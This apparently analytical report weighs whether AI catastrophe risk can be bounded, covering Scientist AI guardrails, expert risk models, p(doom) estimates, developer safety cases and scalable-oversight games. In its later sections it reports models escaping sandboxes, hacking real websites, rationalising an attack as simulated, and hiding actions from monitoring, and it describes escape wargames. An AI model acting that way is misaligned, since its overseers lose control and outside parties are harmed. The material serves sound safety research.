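*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve co-authors, proposed such a guardrail as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The Scientist AI would check each action an AI agent proposed and reject those that were too risky. The paper called for more research on whether this could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hid its goals.

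Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that it began with $30 million and that its backers included the Future of Life Institute. Bengio said the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. LawZero therefore hopes to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

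LawZero's main result so far is a theoretical paper from July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given everything in its training data. Two features are meant to keep it honest:

- **Contextualisation.** Most text enters the training data as "this person claimed X" instead of "X", so the network learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it.
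- **Consequence invariance.** Training never rewards the network for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, so it has no direct incentive to manipulate anyone.

Before the system releases an answer, the network estimates the odds of a specified harm if the system releases it and if the system withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of that harm by a set amount or more.

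This guardrail estimates the probability of harm by approximating an average over all theories, rather than using the most pessimistic plausible one. A theory with 1% of the weight can therefore add at most one percentage point to the estimate. Averaging avoids the search for a worst case but gives up the bound from 2024.

The new paper instead puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one that would raise the odds of harm too far even behind its guardrail. This probability is at most C × R. The paper groups untrained networks by their score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase the share of dangerous networks within a group.

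Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error occurred in 1% of networks, independently of the others, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of networks would make all 10,000. They offer this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. A single flaw could also cause all the errors, as one fault can disable every backup in a reactor. If one network in a million had such a flaw, the share would be at least 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a number to compare with Russell's limit.

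LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions. But the theorem covers only networks that become misaligned. It excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse. A regulator who wanted to bound the total risk of catastrophe would have to add the risks from those errors and from misuse.

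In an experiment published by LawZero on Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, researchers disturbed a model's activations while it read one sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these types of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to tell from its own activations that it is being trained.

Scientist AI is still in development. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating Scientist AI's core components. LawZero had about 25 researchers in 2026 and aimed to have about 70 by the end of the year.

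### Is the true theory on the list?

The 2024 bounds can reach low probabilities with little data because they assume that one of the listed theories is true. In the waterworks example, a guarantee with a one-in-100-million chance of failing requires α to be just below 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. If A were true, about 300 pipe tests would probably be enough to drop B and C at that setting. The rule of three would require 300 million clean trials for the same bound. But if the chemical corroded pipes only in hot weather, all three theories would be wrong, and 300 tests in winter would not reveal it.

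Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show what can happen when none of the theories being considered is true. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. As the coin is tossed, the weight on each theory comes arbitrarily close to 100% infinitely often, so an observer would keep switching between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

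The 2026 paper's answer is to consider every theory that anyone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, and to give shorter ones higher prior weights. This list very probably includes the truth, or something close to it, but the true theory's prior weight could be tiny. If each extra bit of length halves the weight, a 100-byte theory has a prior weight of roughly 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁴¹. α would have to be even lower for the general bound to hold.

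At that setting, the guardrail would also keep theories that match the true one on all past data but predict that the next action would cause a disaster. No past observation could count against such a theory, and describing the disaster might take far fewer than 800 bits. The guardrail might then block almost every action. A higher α would avoid this, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Can anyone compute the weights?

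A computer can update 1,024 weights one by one, but it can't do this for every possible theory of the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights, but say that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder. Small errors matter when the limit is very low, because the bound no longer holds if the network wrongly excludes one pessimistic theory. An agent might also learn for which actions the network's estimates are wrong.

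The 2026 paper likewise proves accuracy only in the limit of enough data and computing power. The network's target is the answer an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data, so even a perfect network would miss a hazard that those data do not reveal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and they have not tested whether current training methods produce a capable enough network.

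### Who defines harm?

People have to decide what counts as harm. Developers using the 2024 paper's approach need a source of data about which outcomes are harmful, though they do not have to write a formal rule. The paper leaves building that source to future work. If people define harm in ordinary language, the system can treat the possible readings of that definition as competing theories and act on the more cautious ones.

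Data cannot always settle which interpretation of harm is right. For example, the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" make the same predictions until the recording fails or somebody tampers with it. A low enough α keeps both theories in consideration, so a guardrail that also counts tampering as harm could block the first attempt at tampering.

In the 2026 paper, the designers choose which event counts as harmful. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this a "very difficult normative question" and do not try to answer it. They add that a definition of harm that still worked when an AI system tried to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their guardrail also depends on silence being the safe option, which may not be true for an AI system that controls a power grid.

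### From one action to billions

Limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk. In the slot-machine experiment, even the guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per pull. If each of 25 pulls carried a 10% risk of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The general bound from 2024 covers all actions at once, so δ stays fixed as the agent acts, but the permitted harm adds up. If a system takes a billion actions a day and each might carry the maximum permitted risk, meeting Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ a year would require a limit of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per action. Most actions could not cause a catastrophe, so a developer might allow risk only for those that could. But the guardrail would then have to identify those actions, including harmless-looking steps in a longer plan.

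The 2026 guardrail has a similar problem because it limits relative increases. If each of 10,000 answers raised the odds of a catastrophe by 0.1%, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, from one in 100 million to about one in 4,600. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk, and suggest a risk budget for a limited period of use. They leave its design to future work, and they assume that the total stays within the limit when they argue that even a perfect predictor would be safe.

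### What the researchers list as unsolved

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues name six open problems:

1. Limiting how far the guardrail overestimates harm and blocks useful actions.
2. Estimating the weights efficiently.
3. Finding a cautious but plausible theory quickly enough to check each action.
4. Deriving bounds from partial theories, since a complete theory of the data would usually be too large to use.
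5. Turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a calculable probability.
6. Correcting for errors in the neural network that estimates the bound, including errors an agent has learned to exploit.

The 2026 paper offers a design for the second and fifth, but still lists estimating the weights efficiently as an open problem. It adds new open problems, which are to bound R for particular threats, test the paper's assumptions about language, and build safety cases for agents that use the predictor.

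## Risk models built from expert judgement

Bengio's guardrail would have a computer weigh every plausible theory of how an action might do harm. Nobody can build that yet, but risk analysts have long done a cruder version by asking people. When they have no record of failures, they break a possible disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each from tests, past incidents or expert opinion, and multiply those probabilities. Many use **structured expert elicitation**, in which several specialists give figures and ranges separately, compare their reasons, and answer again.

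### Probabilistic risk assessment without parts

A reactor analyst can start from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this doesn't carry over. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may find ways to fail that its designers never listed. Their method therefore keeps the search for paths to harm and drops the component data:

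1. Assessors look for hazards by going through what the system can do, what it knows, and what tools and access it has.
2. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society.
3. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the bands into a report card.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

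P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying invented figures of 50%, one in 100 and one in 1,000 gives 5 × 10⁻⁶. If assessors know each factor only to within a tenfold range, the product could span a thousandfold range. They could still use such an estimate to judge that one danger deserves more attention than another. But a developer whose estimate ran from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ could not say whether the system met Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸.

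Wisakanto and colleagues write that the most dependable numerical assurances about advanced AI will be proofs, and that no current method can fully guarantee safety.

### One ransomware attack, step by step

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed attempts to put figures on such paths. The paper models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

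One model covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In it, a gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands money. The table gives the figures assuming AI gives the gang no real help.

| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
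| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Breaking in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious programs | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding the important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Getting the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
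| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The nine most likely probabilities multiply to 6.4%. The expected loss is then

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability assumes that the gang has already completed the step before. But errors in the same direction compound. If all nine probabilities were 10% too high, the estimated chance of success would be about 2.4 times the correct value.

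Even these figures involve a good deal of judgement. To count the gangs, the researchers started from about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with other people's ransomware. They assumed that about a third were ten-person gangs, that 40% of these gangs attacked companies of this size, that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. Their three calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and they settled on 200.

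The researchers checked the model against actual ransom payments. Scaled up to all ransomware attackers, the model implies about $600 million in ransoms a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. This is a good match for such a rough calculation, though ransoms make up only a fifth of the loss in the model.

### Adding AI to the model

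A high score on a hacking test does not show how much money criminals will steal. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test scores as inputs to a risk model rather than measures of risk. In the ransomware model, experts link test results to risk by looking at a task from one of two sets of hacking exercises and estimating what each factor in the table would become if criminals had an AI system that could complete that task.

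Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to take part, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. A single scenario required 50 such judgements per person, so the researchers used only simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. These were five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, each prompted with a different professional background.

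To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies. After 100,000 draws from the simulated experts, the ransomware model gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to criminals | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
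| A system that completes every exercise | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The difference between the $103 million and the earlier $102 million doesn't measure how much AI adds, because the researchers got the earlier figure by multiplying most likely values, without a simulation. The width of the range is more informative. Even for a common crime with years of records, the high figure is about 200 times the low one, and that range covers only uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not variation from year to year.

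Even that range is probably too narrow. The human experts also worked on this scenario, and their estimate of how much AI adds to the total loss was in some cases more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of completing each step but not about quantities such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. No data exist to show which group is closer to the truth.

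Some results appear to be artifacts of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original model, which removed some of the largest losses from the average. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

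Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can help defenders see which steps of an attack AI makes easier and help critics say which figure they dispute. Analysts can also correct such a model over time, because if it predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, they know something in it is wrong.

### Personal estimates of catastrophe

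The best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal estimates rather than outputs of this kind of model. People in the field call them **p(doom)**, short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating one. Each person combines their own views on how fast AI will advance, how hard it is to make safe and how well governments will respond.

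Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected the estimates of the probability of doom from AI that were circulating in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Dario Amodei 10 to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10 to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and in 2023 he put it below 1%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

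The figures don't all describe the same event, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Part of the disagreement also comes from how familiar the experts are with the main ideas of AI safety, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which cites Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). An average of expert opinion therefore depends on which experts the survey reaches.

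A few people have divided their estimates of AI risk into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and by May 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%. He gave numbers mainly because words such as "significant risk" make it hard to see where people disagree.

Carlsmith also says that a long chain of steps may bias the answer, while a short one can hide how many separate things have to happen. The result is very sensitive to the estimator's general mood. Giving each of five steps 60% produces an answer of 8%, while giving each 80% produces 33%. In the ransomware model, records of past attacks limit how much mood can change the answer. Nobody has such records for the steps to an AI takeover. In March 2025, *The Economics of p(doom)*, which divides the probability into four components,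 reported no known expert estimates for any of them.

### The case against using these numbers

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy.

One problem with expert estimates of AI catastrophe risk is the lack of a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down because thousands of similar houses have stood for years and some have burned. There is no known case of an earlier species building machines more capable than itself.

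There is also no agreed theory from which to calculate the risk instead, the way astronomers calculate future eclipses from the Moon's motion. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems would seek power at all.

Finally, nobody can score how well forecasters predict very rare events, and a good record of predicting elections is little evidence of that skill. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not). If an event has a true chance of one in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the forecast is 100 times too high, but on average it worsens the score by less than 0.0001. For comparison, a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A contest would need an enormous number of such questions to expose the error.

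Defenders of the numbers reply that decisions need some figure, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, so their case differs from AI only in degree. The difference is large, though, because the engineers had evidence from damaged seals on earlier flights and a long record of rocket launches.

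Another reply is that experts can give a wide range when a single figure would suggest more certainty than they have. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands for this reason. But the range must be wide enough to include the true value, and experts differ in how well they judge this. An expert who disagrees with most colleagues has some reason to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed their distance from the group average, and found correlations from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. Some experts far from the consensus were apparently as confident as those close to it.

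Defenders also point to other fields. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the NRC, which uses elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. The NRC's use of the method shows that a serious regulator finds it useful, but doesn't show that its estimates are accurate, and major accidents are too rare to check them well. Nuclear experts also judge equipment with decades of operating history.

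Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing against p(doom). None of the replies supplies the missing evidence, though they do support treating a high p(doom) as a reason to investigate. The objection is much weaker against the ransomware model, which has a reference class, a well-understood sequence of steps and new data every year.

### Whether Russell needs the estimates

Russell's claim that AI exceeds the acceptable risk by a factor of millions depends on the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. If they are right, the ratio is meaningless no matter how carefully it is calculated.

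His demand for proof still stands, because it requires only a plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe. He can still quote the company leaders, but only to show that they don't claim to meet a limit of one in a hundred million, since they put the risk at 10 or 25%.

The critique supports Russell's premise that current methods cannot show compliance. If nobody can tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 20% or 0.1%, nobody can show that it is below 10⁻⁸. But the critique applies equally to a developer who reports a reassuring estimate from a panel of experts. If Russell dismisses the companies' figures as guesses, he cannot accept a lower guess as proof, so expert judgement alone could never satisfy his limit.

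### Misuse and loss of control

A regulator who wants to enforce a limit needs an upper bound, but for misuse these models give only an estimate. The ransomware model's high figure of $1.75 billion summarises what the simulated experts believe, although it looks like a 95% bound, and it covers only one kind of attack. To bound all harm from misuse, analysts would have to add up every path to harm, and any path they failed to list would count as zero. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and Murray and colleagues say that their own approach cannot handle entirely new kinds of attack. Carlsmith similarly calls his estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true.

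History can sometimes put an upper bound on a risk. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high the yearly probability of one can have been. By the rule of three, 30 years without an attack would give a bound of about 10% a year. That is ten million times Russell's limit, and it comes from years when would-be attackers had little help from AI.

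Loss of control is even harder to model, and the existing models barely give an estimate for it. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control but has tested it only on cyberattacks. The method multiplies the present level of harm by the estimated increase from AI. For an event that has never happened, the present level is zero, so the result is zero too. Experts would have to supply the whole probability themselves, which amounts to asking them directly how likely an AI catastrophe is. More evidence would help, but *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect ways of gathering it typically require building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if there is one.

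Touzet and colleagues, who also work mostly at SaferAI, would not rely on probabilities alone for the worst outcomes. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Current AI systems are too opaque for such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that engineers can prove safe.

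## What developers' empirical safety evidence supports

Companies that build the most capable AI models train a model, test it, watch how it behaves inside the company, and then argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, without waiting for proofs. Russell's fifth premise is that such evidence cannot show that a model meets a risk limit such as one in a hundred million a year. Anthropic now publishes long assessments of its own models, but it does not claim that they meet such a limit, and it describes the risk of catastrophe in words rather than numbers.

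### Ratings in words

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in misaligned ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic roughly defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour, other than honest mistakes, that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Work on the report took six months and drew on hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

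Anthropic has since rated its models several more times, including in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026).

| Date | Risk assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misaligned actions by models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Misaligned actions | Very low |
| February 2026 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model | Very low |
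| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misaligned actions by models up to "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally | Low |

These words could mean a chance of one in a thousand or one in a billion, over a month or a model's whole life, but they do show whether a developer thinks risk is rising or falling. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic considered its new model riskier than the earlier ones, and that in August it raised its risk rating by one step because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

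Outside reviewers have not always accepted the ratings. METR, which tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had access to unpublished material when it examined the February rating for automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The risk may still have been very low, but a regulator could not have known that from Anthropic's argument.

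### A calculation without numbers

Anthropic's reasoning in August has the form of a calculation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. Anthropic separates misalignment that it already knows about from unknown kinds, and divides the unknown kinds into those that would appear in many situations and those that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

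risk = P(the misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic then argues that most of these factors are low or very low. Suppose that the middle factor is the chance that the misalignment would cause a catastrophe within a year if nobody intervened. A reader who takes "low" to mean 10% for all three factors would get a combined risk of one in 1,000, while a reader who takes it to mean 1% would get one in a million. To meet Russell's limit, the three factors would have to average about 0.2%.

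Anthropic reasoned that the risk from the pathways it examined was "very low", but rated it "low" because it had become less certain of that reasoning. This is the model uncertainty that Ord and colleagues describe. Without figures, nobody can check whether raising the rating by one step was enough.

Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against its overseers without leaving evidence. In tests, Anthropic's models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. If the models cannot hide misalignment, failing to find any is good evidence that they are not misaligned.

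How good the evidence is depends on how often the checks would miss a misaligned model. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is severely misaligned, and that its checks would miss such a model 10% of the time. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

That is a tenfold improvement, which is useful but far short of Russell's limit. Even if a severely misaligned model had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, meeting the limit would require checks that miss fewer than about one in 50,000 such models. To show this by the rule of three, the developer would have to run its checks on about 160,000 deliberately misaligned models and catch every one.

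Anthropic also has few coherently or subtly misaligned research models on which to test its checks, because such models are hard to produce. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists this same difficulty as one reason to expect little danger.

### What the checks missed

Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that its miss rate was not tiny. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest break-in by an Anthropic model during testing happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that the environment was simulated.

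By Mowshowitz's count, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites three times. He cites these incidents against Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour. The hacking rate was about one in 47,000, with a 95% upper bound of about one in 18,000 if the runs were independent. Developers can therefore use empirical evidence to estimate and bound the rate of such incidents, but only those that somebody eventually finds.

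Another safeguard is the set of automatic filters Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters were off for 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing how well the filters recognise dangerous requests would not have revealed that they were off.

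### How a safety case works

Anthropic's pilot report was the first safety case in which a leading AI developer addressed misalignment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). To make a safety case, a developer starts with a main claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and breaks it into smaller claims that together imply it. The developer must then explain why the evidence supports each smaller claim.

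Take **debate**, a method in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. A developer who used debate to train a model to be honest might make four claims:

1. Honest answers win the game more reliably than dishonest ones.
2. Training has produced a model that plays the game well.
3. The model stays as honest in use as it was in training.
4. In this particular use, the remaining dishonest answers would not cause a catastrophe.

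The case depends on all four being true. If the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be about 81% sure of all four if the doubts are independent, and that figure could be as low as 80% if they are not. That leaves a nearly 20% chance that the argument fails, far above the one-in-a-million chance that Russell's limit could require.

Even the 95% is hard to justify. Training scores can support the second claim, but the first is about one particular game, and there is no collection of similar games in which it held 95% of the time. The percentage would therefore express a belief, like the expert estimates of catastrophe. The developer may also have left out a fifth claim that the case needs, and nobody can measure the chance of that by examining the other four.

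Developers have usually planned to argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, that it is aligned, or that controls would stop it. But Bowman found that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, and that these three arguments were inadequate for them. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is a narrower inability argument, that the model could do harm but could not hide it. Like other inability arguments, it will stop holding as models improve.

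### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers have mostly written theirs at the end, to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. Language model developers often argue instead that they looked for problems and found none.

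They also found that one published framework gave evidence for the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but didn't explain why that evidence was enough. Safety engineers call the result of treating safety work as a formality "paper safety". Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that safety cases distort developers' thinking and believes developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

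OpenAI has since met part of the complaint about timing. In September 2026 it wrote that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage it asks whether the protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

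Evidence can be judged "sufficient" only against a standard. In ordinary safety engineering, setting an acceptable level of risk is one of the steps behind a safety case. A safety case therefore still requires a limit, because its purpose is to show that the system meets it.

### Games between weak and strong models

The nearest thing to a number comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Tegmark is one of the four authors. **Scalable oversight** is the plan of using weaker, trusted AI models to supervise stronger ones, and the researchers measured how often the weaker model succeeds. They used four games:

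| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer among them by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden flaw that another model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

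For each game, they had many pairs of models play and gave every model two scores on the Elo scale from chess, G as overseer and H as opponent. The scores predict that

P(overseer wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the scores are equal, and one time in 11 when its score is 400 points lower. The researchers fitted lines relating these scores to a model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. The table gives the overseer's predicted success when its opponent is 400 points higher on that ranking.

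The predictions already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a game gives the overseer a 1,000-point advantage over an equally able opponent, each point of ability adds one point to either side's score, and the opponent is 1,000 points more able. In a single step, the advantages cancel out and the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, the overseer in each step wins about 95% of the time, and both steps succeed about 90% of the time. If the game favours the opponent at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

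In three of the games, extra ability helped overseers more than opponents. Backdoor Code was the exception, but there stronger models were only more likely to write flaws that worked, not better at hiding them. In Debate, a judge who guessed would be right half the time, which makes that result less impressive.

### From a game to losing control

Engels and colleagues propose that the same method, applied to more realistic games, would give an estimate of Tegmark's Compton constant, the probability p that powerful AI escapes human control. People would also have to keep control afterwards. If a new round of oversight happens every τ years and each can fail permanently, the chance of still being in control after t years is

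(1 − p)^(t/τ).

If p is 10% and there is a round every six months, the chance would fall to half in about 3.3 years. At that pace, p would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to stay within Russell's limit.

PC Gamer attributed to Tegmark a calculated danger of 90%, which is close to the overseer's failure rate of 86.5 to 90.6% in three of the four games. If the figure came from those results, the inference is unsound. The method calls for realistic games, which these were not, and at the same gap in ability, the failure rate ranged from 48% in Debate to 91% in Wargames. The rate also varies greatly with the size of the gap, and nobody knows how large the gap between a real overseer and a superhuman system would be.

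The researchers also instructed the opponent in Wargames to try to escape. Their result is the chance that an attempted escape succeeds, in a story whose outcome a third model decides. If, to use invented figures, a real system would attempt escape one time in ten, and people would fail to regain control after one escape in ten, a 90.6% failure rate would imply a 0.9% chance of permanently losing control.

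Other simplifications make oversight look too easy. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code are often obvious to people, and real flaws can be spread across many files. Advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Multiplying the success rates of successive steps also assumes that a weakness in one step does not carry over to the next.

Realistic games would not establish Russell's figure either. The researchers ran 50 wargames for each pair of models, so even if an overseer had succeeded in all 50, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 6%. The experiments can show that a form of oversight is too weak, and they can help developers choose tasks in which overseers improve faster than their opponents.

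### Learning from small failures

Defenders of empirical alignment can point out that no single check has to be nearly perfect. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. It also changes these layers after incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely only on isolating its models. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings.

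In September, one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Downer thinks aviation became safe in the same way, by correcting designs after each failure.

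OpenAI has tried to measure the improvement by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But the company had designed the safeguards after seeing those incidents. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways misalignment could cause a catastrophe, arguing that having answers to those eight is little evidence of safety against dangers not on the list.

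METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, found further weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

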